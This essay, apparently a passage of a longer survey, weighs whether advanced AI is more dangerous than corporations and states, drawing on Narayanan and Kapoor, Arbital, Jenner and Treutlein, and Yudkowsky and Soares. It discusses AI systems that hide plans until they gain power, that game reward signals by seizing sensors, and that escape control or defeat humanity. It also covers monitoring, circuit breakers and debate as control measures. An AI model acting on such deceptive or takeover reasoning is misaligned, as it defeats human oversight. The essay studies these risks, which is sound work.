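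Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, because one that planned to disempower humanity would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself says that such a system would be unlikely to reveal its plans when he discusses deception.

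Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that compares different ways of assigning values to outcomes. In a simplified version, a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which can lead to any of 99 others. If we assign different values to the hundred outcomes at random, there is a 99% chance that the best one requires staying on.

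Thorstad replies that training doesn't give a system random values. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of worse options doesn't make it likely that he wanted one of them. So the disagreement is about how closely training makes a system's goals match what its designers want, which the theorem doesn't address.

### AI as normal technology

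Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor also think people can keep AI under control, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations in charge throughout.

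They expect change to be slow because much has to happen between the invention of an AI method and its effects on society. Someone has to turn the method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws often have to adapt. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

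AI has shown similar delays. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists because AI was bound to outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction.

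Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a program made by the medical software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer. Failures like this give hospitals a reason to be cautious, but hospitals discovered this one by using the program on patients.

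The Knight Institute essay's argument about control depends on the difference between capability and power. A very capable system can do little damage without access to money, weapons or important computer networks. Doomers tend to assume that capable AI will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving it acceptable aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from becoming powerful. They would give each system access only to what it needs for its task, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit, and have people step in when monitoring picks up odd behaviour. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI, much as factory workers now supervise machines.

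They also doubt that AI would easily outwit its supervisors, because the supervisors would have their own AI tools. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, and researchers can test both predictions. Grace likewise compares AI with humans who have the latest tools. One reader replied that if AI becomes better than humans, two AI systems working together should beat a human working with one AI system.

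Companies also have commercial reasons to keep AI under control. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was known for caution and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because social harms are much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than crashes are to a car, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

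Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that further research could show whether it is. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard nuclear war as speculative, because further observations are unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about it. So they are more confident that states pose some risk of catastrophe than that misaligned AI does.

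They doubt catastrophic misalignment mainly because organisations try out new systems on less important tasks first. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect the system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

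In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view that AI causes harm or good when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 poses a problem for their view, because the harm didn't depend on other organisations adopting OpenAI's agents.

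In the guide they also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong. They think this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. At the time, they believed researchers were nowhere close to it. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk he published that July, that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He thought people should take the possibility seriously, but he wasn't very worried about it.

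### Comparing AI with technologies or with agents

Grace compares AI with corporations, which pursue goals of their own, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with other technologies that people use. Strictly speaking, Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold the parity claim, because they don't treat AI as a source of danger in its own right. They worry more about people and organisations using AI, for example to carry out mass surveillance or concentrate power, and they consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

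The two comparisons are easy to confuse. When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal technology", they have in mind something closer to an electricity grid than to an agent with opinions and plans. One contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead pictures "normal technology" AIs as about as safe as humans and similar to C-3PO, the Star Wars robot, which is an agent of that kind.

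Their essay also excludes military AI, the area in which organisations are most dangerous, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as a nuclear-armed state therefore can't simply adopt their conclusion that AI is manageable. They don't offer a P(doom) either. They think nobody can justify such a number, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

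In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges takes the related view that AI is dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, "but perhaps more so". Gyges points out that older accounts of doom often imagined a machine in a basement that rapidly improved itself until it outstripped human society. Today's AI needs so much electricity and computing hardware that only about five companies do frontier research, so there are far fewer places to watch. Gyges admits that this reassurance would disappear if someone invented much more efficient computers or algorithms.

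### Humans already control superhuman organisations

Hinton has argued that humanity may struggle to control advanced AI because we lack examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, answers that states and large corporations are such examples. They could do enormous damage, yet people have so far steered them mostly to humanity's benefit.

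Bowkis adds the caveat that people who manage to control a powerful organisation do it through another of similar power, as when one state imposes sanctions on another or the European Union passes laws to limit misinformation on social media. Even then, they don't always succeed. So the history of states and corporations shows that people can use one strong agent against another, provided that at least one of them already answers to people and the two don't join forces. It doesn't show that weak agents can control strong ones unaided. Runciman fears that states, corporations and machines might one day join forces.

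Bowkis suggests a similar arrangement for AI. In a technique called debate, two equally capable models argue against each other and a human judge decides which one wins, so each gains by exposing the other's lies. Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to get away with. It could also fail if the models became so capable that the judge couldn't follow their arguments.

Bowkis thinks Hinton's statement is wrong, and his argument gives a reason to hope that people can control AI, but he rejects the idea that this is easy. Even people who grow up with their society's values sometimes abandon them when the incentive is large enough, as politicians do when they take bribes. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, even a small failure rate would be a serious concern.

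### What governments should do on this view

People who expect AI to be manageable still want governments to act. In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and limit the damage. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, duties to report accidents and more technical expertise in government. They would put most defences at the point where an attack does its damage. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and controls on dangerous biological materials can stop a terrorist whether or not AI helped him.

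They reject what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few organisations through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Knowledge of how to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling, so they think governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. Society would also come to depend on a few models, and a flaw in one could expose every product that used it to attack.

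They also object to building what they call AI organisations, complex groups of AI agents that operate in parallel with human organisations and under the developer's control. They would prefer existing organisations to adopt AI agents. So even someone who thinks AI is normal technology may worry that AI that works like an organisation could gain the autonomy and resources they want to withhold from AI.

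Some of these policies would be dangerous if Narayanan and Kapoor turned out to be wrong. Letting anyone download powerful models prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting the models might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor fear. They acknowledge this conflict and recommend promoting open models cautiously, while staying ready to change course.

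Someone can also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy but disagree with them about safety. In May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they replied to a writer who accepted that AI's economic effects so far look like those of a normal technology, but who wanted governments to restrict what companies can release. He thought AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas, as it had in hacking and biology. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that governments can improve resilience without such extraordinary powers, though they admitted that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

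Gyges favours safety evaluations, conditions that a model must meet before release, and research into how AI models work internally. Gyges thinks that campaigning for a complete ban makes these measures harder to achieve. But Gyges isn't confident that governments would handle AI well without a ban, and writes that society already struggles to manage itself and may not make good collective decisions about AI.

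## The case that AI will be far more dangerous than any organisation

People who think AI will be far more dangerous than any organisation usually agree that a large company or a state is more capable than any single person. But they think organisations are still limited by the people in them, and that AI will not be. If they are right, humanity's experience with companies and states is a poor guide to living with a superintelligence.

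### Whether organisations are already superintelligent

In 2012 Sebastian Benthall accepted the logic of the argument that an intelligent enough machine will improve its own intelligence until it is dangerously powerful, but he thought organisations already fitted the description. Economists describe them as having preferences, they are good at achieving their goals, and many buy computers, hire analysts and fund AI research to become more intelligent. He counted an organisation's computers as part of the organisation.

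Benthall had discussed the idea with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. Muehlhauser used "superhuman intelligence" to mean an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill, from proving theorems to composing music. Organisations are better than most people at some things, such as drilling for oil, but not at everything. They also rely on human brains, which are limited by the size of the skull, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that only the skills an organisation needs for its goals should count, so whether an oil company can compose music is irrelevant to its intelligence.

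An anonymous commenter objected that in the argument Benthall was discussing, intelligence means the power to achieve goals efficiently across many domains. Muehlhauser gave a similar definition and referred readers to the anonymous comment. By this definition, an oil company could be superb at drilling without being superintelligent. Benthall answered that organisations also use information technology, so they share most of the advantages people expect AI to have.

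Much of the discussion was about self-improvement. Benthall gave the example of a software company whose developers improve the program they use to track bugs. The better program helps them improve everything else they write, including the program itself. Other commenters replied that the company can't improve its developers in the same way. It can train or replace them, but it can't rewrite the way they think or copy one developer's knowledge into another's head. One commenter estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits of information per second, compared with about 10 million for the nerve from the eye to the brain. If so, the links between the members of an organisation are over 100,000 times slower than some of the links inside each member.

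Another commenter cited research by Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who found, in data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies, that profit per employee falls as the number of employees grows. Benthall pointed out that a company with falling returns can still be enormously powerful, and asked why a growing AI wouldn't have similar trouble coordinating its parts. The commenter answered that companies would work much better if they could brainwash their employees into caring only about the company, and that an AI's designers might be able to do something like this.

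Benthall counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, which makes his comparison less reassuring than it looks. If a company becomes superhuman because it runs a superhuman AI, that is no evidence that AI is only as dangerous as a group of people.

### What a large group of people cannot do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, compares organisations with individuals task by task. Organisations are far better than individuals at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner.

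Organisations have much less of an advantage over individuals when the work needs a single mind. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. The company could find its strongest player and let her choose the moves, but it probably couldn't play much better than she could alone, so it would lose to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a crowd of people who chose their moves together over the internet. Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, since an employee can often see a better plan than the one her company is following. It supports this claim with examples rather than measurements.

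In 2016 the program AlphaGo did what the imaginary company couldn't and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Google owned the laboratory that built AlphaGo, so an organisation had become superhuman at Go by Benthall's definition. On Arbital's view, the ability belonged to the program, and no number of extra Go players would have produced it.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses three terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain the difference. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people do, a collective superintelligence combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence has thoughts people could not have. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity, though Einstein did. One reader disagreed that the kinds are so separate, because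 he saw no reason why a clever enough arrangement of ordinary minds couldn't imitate a greater one, although nobody knows how far this could go.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show why adding people helps little with some problems. Each person on a team proposes one idea, and the team uses the best one. The quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Miles simulated this and reported that the best idea averaged about 125 for a team of 100 people and 135 for a team of 1,000.

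His figures would require a standard deviation of only about 10 or 11, but he describes one of 20. With 20, the averages are about 150 for 100 people and 165 for 1,000. His point still holds. Even if all seven billion people alive at the time had proposed an idea, the best would have averaged only about 228. Going from 1,000 people to seven billion multiplies the team's size by seven million but improves its best idea by less than 40%.

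Miles thinks the model still overestimates companies. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, but colleagues often have the same ideas and miss the same ones. It also assumes that the team will recognise its best idea. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee looked like a mistake to an expert commentator, though Miles says it more or less won the game. If a company had been playing, managers would almost certainly have rejected that move when an employee suggested it.

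Organisations are also no faster than their members at work that has to happen in order. A hundred people can add up a long list of numbers much faster than one person, because each can take part of the list, but they can't divide up a simulation like this, because nobody can work out the hundredth second before the ninety-ninth is finished. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, hiring more people can never make it more than ten times faster. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person could speed up those steps as well, unless they involved waiting for a physical process, such as a crop growing.

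Miles adds that their slowness helps people to control companies, because even governments can sometimes react in time.

### Advantages an AI might have over an organisation

Arbital lists ways a hostile superintelligence might differ from a corporation, using the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

- **Self-improvement.** The AI could rewrite the basic methods by which it thinks. A corporation can reorganise its staff, but this often produces more bureaucracy and never produces executives with better brains.
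- **Speed.** It could think and act faster than people or corporations can respond.
- **A bigger single mind.** It could run one mind on more hardware, so that all the parts of a hard problem were in one place. A corporation has to hire more people, who then have to explain the problem to one another.
- **Copies that cooperate.** As more computing power became available, it could make copies of itself that all wanted the same thing. Employees also want promotions, free time and to stay out of prison.
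- **Indifference to human survival.** It would really be willing to kill everyone. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips.

Speed and self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one laboratory is two months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI starts to think a thousand times faster than a person. The AI could do about 167 years' worth of thinking in those two months. Corporations rarely get so far ahead, and each has to deal with other corporations, governments and customers who think as fast as it does. An AI that could destroy its rivals would not need to bargain with them. Arbital suggests that a superintelligence might escape the need to deal with others altogether, for example by learning to design its own organisms or microscopic machines.

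*The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, argues that AI is nothing special because the world already has billions of intelligent humans. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies on LessWrong, replies that being digital would be enough for AI to transform the world, because digital minds are fast, easy to copy and able to coordinate their goals. This reply doesn't require AI to have better ideas than people.

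These advantages are mostly predictions about a system that didn't exist when Arbital's page appeared, and some may be overstated. In the discussion of Benthall's post, one commenter doubted that copies of a human mind would cooperate for long, because copies running on different machines would have different experiences and soon find each other as hard to predict as strangers. Copies of an AI with a simple, fixed goal might not have this problem, but copies of one with many loosely connected goals might.

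Indifference to human survival raises the risk of extinction more than the risk of disempowerment. A company's directors have a strong personal reason not to kill everyone, but no such reason to avoid ruling over people outside the company.

### Whether the comparison with corporations is a fallacy

Arbital claims that using the comparison to argue that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations is a version of the "harmless supernova fallacy". Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Harmless supernova fallacy* (2017) defines this as a group of arguments that would work equally well to show that almost anything, including an exploding star, is harmless.

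Calling both corporations and AI "superintelligent" doesn't show that company law will keep AI safe. That inference is a form of the argument "precedented, therefore harmless". Hydrogen bombs and supernovas both release enormous heat by fusing light elements, but it doesn't follow that governments can regulate supernovas because they have kept hydrogen bombs away from terrorists.

The charge is unfair to most people who argue that AI is as dangerous as human organisations. Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as a nuclear-armed state isn't calling it harmless. Grace doesn't rely on a shared label either, since she accepts that AI and corporations differ and asks for evidence that the differences are large enough to lead to extinction.

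Arbital's charge of fallacy also holds only to the extent that the differences it lists are real and relevant to the question. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself, or that its copies will cooperate perfectly, can argue that AI is about as dangerous as human organisations without committing a fallacy. Those doubts may be mistaken, but calling the argument a fallacy doesn't show that they are.

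Grace and Arbital each object that the argument they are criticising proves too much. Grace says the standard case for doom would also show that corporations will destroy us, and Arbital says the reassuring comparison of AI to organisations would also show that a supernova is safe. Both objections could be correct, and if they are, neither argument works without evidence about how much AI will differ from organisations.

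Arbital also accuses people who say that corporations are the real danger of derailing the discussion, unless they have already argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently unlikely. Benthall's post comes close to this, since he accepted the argument about AI and then said he was more worried about something else. But in the comments he argued that a machine that improved only its software would probably stop getting much better at many kinds of problem, because computer scientists have proved that they are hard for any algorithm. Another commenter replied that he would feel much safer if somebody could prove such a limit for AI as a whole and work out where it lay. The location matters because AI could still be dangerous if the limit were far above human ability.

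### Parity as a stage that AI passes through

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied to Grace in 2022. Much of her case concerns AI somewhat more capable than the best humans, which she doubts could take over. Jenner and Treutlein think the question should be about more capable systems, because people will keep improving AI until some systems can disempower humanity.

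They expect this because people will want AI to do increasingly difficult things. Some goals, such as preventing all disease, are difficult in themselves, and others become harder through competition. An AI that is extremely good at placing political advertisements might win an election without being dangerous, but once the other party has a similar AI, winning requires a better one. Eventually people will want to do things that are harder than disempowering humanity, and the systems that can do them will be dangerous unless they have acceptable goals.

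This treats difficulty as a single scale, which it may not be. A system could be very good at designing drugs but unable to deceive people or run an army. Jenner and Treutlein would probably answer that the hardest goals need many abilities at once. They point out that if all of humanity has failed to achieve something, any system that reliably achieves it must find a route that people haven't found. They think most such routes would include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. So they reject the suggestion that companies could get everything they want from AI that sticks to familiar methods.

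They also disagree with Grace about whether small errors in an AI's goals are dangerous. They accept that one kind of small error is harmless, and the mathematics is short. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is for people, and V(x) the score the AI gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε. The AI chooses the outcome a that has the highest V, while the best outcome for people would have been b. Then

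U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the AI prefers a to b. People therefore lose at most 2ε. For example, if outcomes range from 0 to 100 and the AI's scores are never wrong by more than 1 point, the AI's choice is at most 2 points worse than the best one.

Jenner and Treutlein worry about errors that are tiny in ordinary situations and huge in a few unusual ones. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it when its results look good to them. The scores might be nearly right as long as the AI does its job honestly. But an AI that took over the cameras and sensors could make everything look perfect while the real situation was terrible, so the score V would be 100 and the true value U would be 0. The guarantee would then limit people's loss only to 200 points on a 100-point scale, which rules nothing out. A more capable AI would also be better at finding such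 cases.

Grace points out that AI can produce convincing human faces, even though slight distortions make a face look wrong. This suggests that AI can learn delicate human standards accurately. Jenner and Treutlein reply that an AI can make faces by imitating the millions in its training data, but has no examples to imitate when the goal is something nobody has achieved before. Instead of imitating examples, a developer might search for the image that scores highest with a program that judges faces, but that image isn't a face.

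In response to Grace's comparison of AI with corporations, they argue that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It consists of a fairly small number of people, who only partly share its aims and find it hard to coordinate. They think competition between firms could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but that this would happen much more slowly than AI is improving.

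*AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, sets the same standard. Karnofsky is concerned about AI that could defeat the combined forces of the entire world, which no company could do. He thinks anyone who believes such an AI is coming should already be worried, before hearing any argument about why it might attack. Very few things that people own could end civilisation if they "tried". Karnofsky expects to talk past anyone who doesn't believe AI could become this powerful.

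On this view, AI might be about as dangerous as a large company for some years before becoming more dangerous. A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply objected that humanity will also become more capable in the meantime. In the 1530s, 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and an even smaller modern force could probably defeat that empire today. By the argument's logic, soldiers should eventually become so powerful that one could take over the world. No soldier can, because everyone else has modern weapons too. People may likewise get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

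The answer was that AI will probably improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, and nobody yet knows how well AI systems can supervise one another. There may also be no visible takeover to resist. People might still own the economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they want from it. The reader replied that this might be no worse than living with corporations and states, but he still thought the world would lose a great deal if humans gradually lost their influence.

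Jenner and Treutlein also draw a conditional conclusion, that an existential catastrophe is likely eventually if AI keeps advancing without major progress in alignment. They accept that people won't knowingly release a disastrous system, so their argument depends on trial and error failing, either because nobody notices the damage or because safety methods that had always worked suddenly stop working. Someone who expects major progress in alignment could accept this argument and still have a low P(doom).

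### Near-certain doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best-known recent case for near-certain doom. It starts from how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a modern AI system consists mainly of numbers, hundreds of billions of them or more, that a computer adjusts during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. When a chatbot threatens a journalist, its developers have no faulty line of code to find and correct.

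The rest of the argument follows the standard case that Grace criticises, but with far more confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence is "vanishingly unlikely" to share human values, and expect it to take the resources people need to survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. A spectator can be sure that Stockfish will win without knowing which moves it will play. In the same way, they can't predict exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, because that would require planning as well as it does.

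The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who began with an extra queen would be the clear favourite against Stockfish. In a conflict with AI, humanity would begin with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons, although it would lose much of this advantage if it had already let AI run them.

Near-certainty of doom also requires great confidence in every step of the argument. Suppose doom requires that a superintelligence has bad goals, that it can defeat humanity, and that its victory kills everyone. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the risk at about 73%. To reach 95%, she would need to be more than 98% sure of each step. Someone who gives each step only a 50% chance would still put the risk at 12.5%, enough to count as a doomer by the 10% threshold. Someone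 can therefore reject the book's confidence without accepting that AI is only as dangerous as human organisations.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments everywhere to halt the large-scale development of general AI, possibly with exceptions for specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Solving protein folding was one of Arbital's examples of how an AI might gain an advantage over everyone else. AlphaFold has since made great progress on that problem, but it doesn't make plans to act in the world. The possible exception for it shows that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fear scientific skill alone.

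Reviewers disagreed about the book. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts, though he hoped Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI's abilities, thought the situation worrying but "not nearly as worrying" as they suggest. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker wrote that the book fails to make an evidence-based scientific case. His criticism is partly fair, because the book relies heavily on analogies and nobody has observed a superintelligence, but that lack of observations also limits the evidence that one would be manageable.

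### Whether a superintelligence might be weak

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy, has argued that even a superintelligence would find it very hard to destroy humanity. In his view, intelligence would not make it all-knowing or all-powerful, and taking over the world would involve too many steps that require money or depend on complex systems that are hard to predict. He therefore expects even a misaligned AI with no safeguards to fail. By 2026 he considered extinction highly unlikely but not impossible.

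A critic answered that year that an AI would only need to be better than people, not able to do anything imaginable. Ball had criticised Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. The critic accepted that Ball might be right, but said the case for doom doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claim because building a biological weapon doesn't require rediscovering relativity.

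The critic compares AI to a tiger cub. Someone who takes one home should ask what it will be able to do in a year. The critic argues that people should likewise imagine a world with a billion robots, in which AI does almost every job and runs the armed forces, the media and the biological laboratories. In that world, on the critic's view, AI could kill everyone without being a superintelligence. Ball himself expects AI to become so embedded in infrastructure and large organisations that people will struggle to imagine life without it.

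Another commenter noted that Ball's argument would also show that humans can't cause human extinction, since they too need money and must deal with unpredictable systems. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the argument shows extinction is impossible, but not to someone who thinks human organisations are very unlikely to kill everyone and AI is about as unlikely to do so.

The tiger comparison also has a weakness. The imagined AI is dangerous largely because people have given it control of armies and laboratories, and they could refuse to. One commenter doubted that most of humanity, let alone everyone, would necessarily die even if people did hand over control. The critic described an AI that releases a new disease every week, destroys crops and sends drones after the survivors, and asked what was impossible about it. But even if extinction could happen this way, it may not be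 likely, and a claim that AI and organisations pose an equal risk of extinction is about likelihood.

How quickly dangerous AI becomes superintelligent also matters. One participant in the discussion thought that if AI can cause serious harm well before it is superintelligent, it might take about 20 more years to become overwhelmingly powerful. People who expect such a gradual change tend to tolerate continued development more, because they think society will have time to learn how to control each generation of AI before the next arrives. Those who expect superintelligence within a few years of the first dangerous systems don't think there will be time. They may also think that controlling weaker AI would teach people little about controlling a much stronger one.

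## The case that organisations are themselves dangerous enough for catastrophe

Grace's comparison of AI with corporations reassures only people who are confident that human organisations won't destroy civilisation. Others can accept the comparison and worry more about AI as a result. For example, someone who thinks that governments with nuclear weapons might well cause a catastrophe has reason to be alarmed if AI is as dangerous as a government.

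### Governments as the comparison

One reply to Grace is that corporations aren't the most powerful human organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far larger and stronger than any company. People who fear AI expect the worst dangers to come from the most powerful systems, or from groups of cooperating systems, so a fair comparison should include the most powerful organisations.

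The standard case for doom allows for a quick disaster or a gradual loss of control, and the reply argues that governments have gone some way towards both. They have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times, although a nuclear war would be less severe than the disasters doomers have in mind. Some governments have also seized great power and brought ruin on huge numbers of people. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. But according to the reply, technological and economic change could plausibly, though not probably, end both patterns.

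Corporations may owe their better record partly to governments. No government would let a large company keep its own nuclear arsenal, and the reply suggests that some companies would if they could. Powerful states may also restrain any company that threatens to rival them. If so, Grace is reassured by organisations that stronger organisations restrain, and nothing comparable would restrain an AI stronger than any state.

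The reply's author imagines contact with another Earth, where people have never formed a group larger than a family. Some of them hope that larger organisations would make them richer, while others fear that such organisations would cause a global catastrophe. It would be a mistake to advise them based on our experience of companies but not of governments. A reader objected that governments are supposed to protect their citizens, while companies answer to their stakeholders. That difference might make governments safer, but governments built their nuclear arsenals to protect their citizens.

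The author concludes that it is unclear whether the record of human organisations, including governments, supports or undermines the case for AI doom, although the record of corporations alone may seem to undermine it.

### Two nuclear near-misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later recalled that the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might already have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. By most accounts, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him, though witnesses disagreed about how close the captain came to firing.

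On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

Someone who fears organisations will stress how much depended on luck, since Arkhipov could have been on a different submarine. A sceptic will answer that several other things still had to go wrong before a war began. If Petrov had reported a real attack, Soviet leaders would have had to decide to retaliate within minutes, and they might have waited for radar to confirm it. Nobody knows how likely each near-miss was to lead to war, but the probability matters a great deal. If there have been ten, and each had a 10% chance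 of starting a nuclear war, the world had only about a 35% chance of getting through all of them, compared with about 90% if each had a 1% chance.

AI could make such episodes more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that automated warfare would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that some states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances against this, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do the same. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy, for the view that an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in 1962 that American and Soviet officials avoided.

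Rendall and colleagues also expect rivals to misjudge each other's strength, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A state might be quicker to fire first if it feared that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines or shoot down all of its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if a superintelligence were behind them. But a state could still act on that fear if it were mistaken. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could also make war less likely, for instance by helping to monitor arms control agreements or making decisions more rational.

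### Harm without a war

The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year. At that rate it would kill over 700 million in a century, not far short of the forecasters' threshold for a catastrophe, though their definition requires the deaths to occur within five years. Tobacco companies don't want to kill their customers, but they profit from selling a product that kills many of them.

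*On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, an essay sceptical of AI doom, makes much the same comparison as Quiet Babylon, calling large corporations "profit robots". One example is Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to hide their emissions during official tests. The essay argues that a company treats the law as a financial risk because it has no morals and can't go to prison. Customers couldn't easily discipline Volkswagen because they didn't know about the cheating. Even the owners of companies are mostly other organisations, such as investment funds. The essay says that people directly own only 6% of Shell.

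The essay may overstate how far companies act on their own. People at Volkswagen designed the software and hid it, and some of them went to prison. The essay also calls it "a bit dramatic" to describe corporations as an existential risk, and the danger it attributes to AI is that corporations will gain more powerful means. Someone who accepts all of this could believe that AI and corporations are equally dangerous and still have a very low P(doom).

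Other people draw a more alarming conclusion from the same scandals. One writer adds oil companies that funded climate denial and the drug company Purdue Pharma, which failed to disclose how addictive its painkiller OxyContin was. Each company was more capable than any individual and consisted of people who mostly wanted to treat others well, yet it acted against human welfare. The writer therefore doubts that a superintelligence would be kind by default. Even if these companies served their directors, an AI that served only a few people would be little comfort to everyone else. The examples are good evidence that capable systems don't automatically behave well, but much weaker evidence that such systems kill everyone, since none of these companies came close to doing so.

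### How much survival so far can show

No organisation has destroyed humanity yet, but a short record without catastrophe is consistent with a wide range of risks. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 81 years ago. Suppose the annual chance of nuclear war has been constant since then and will remain so.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
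|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

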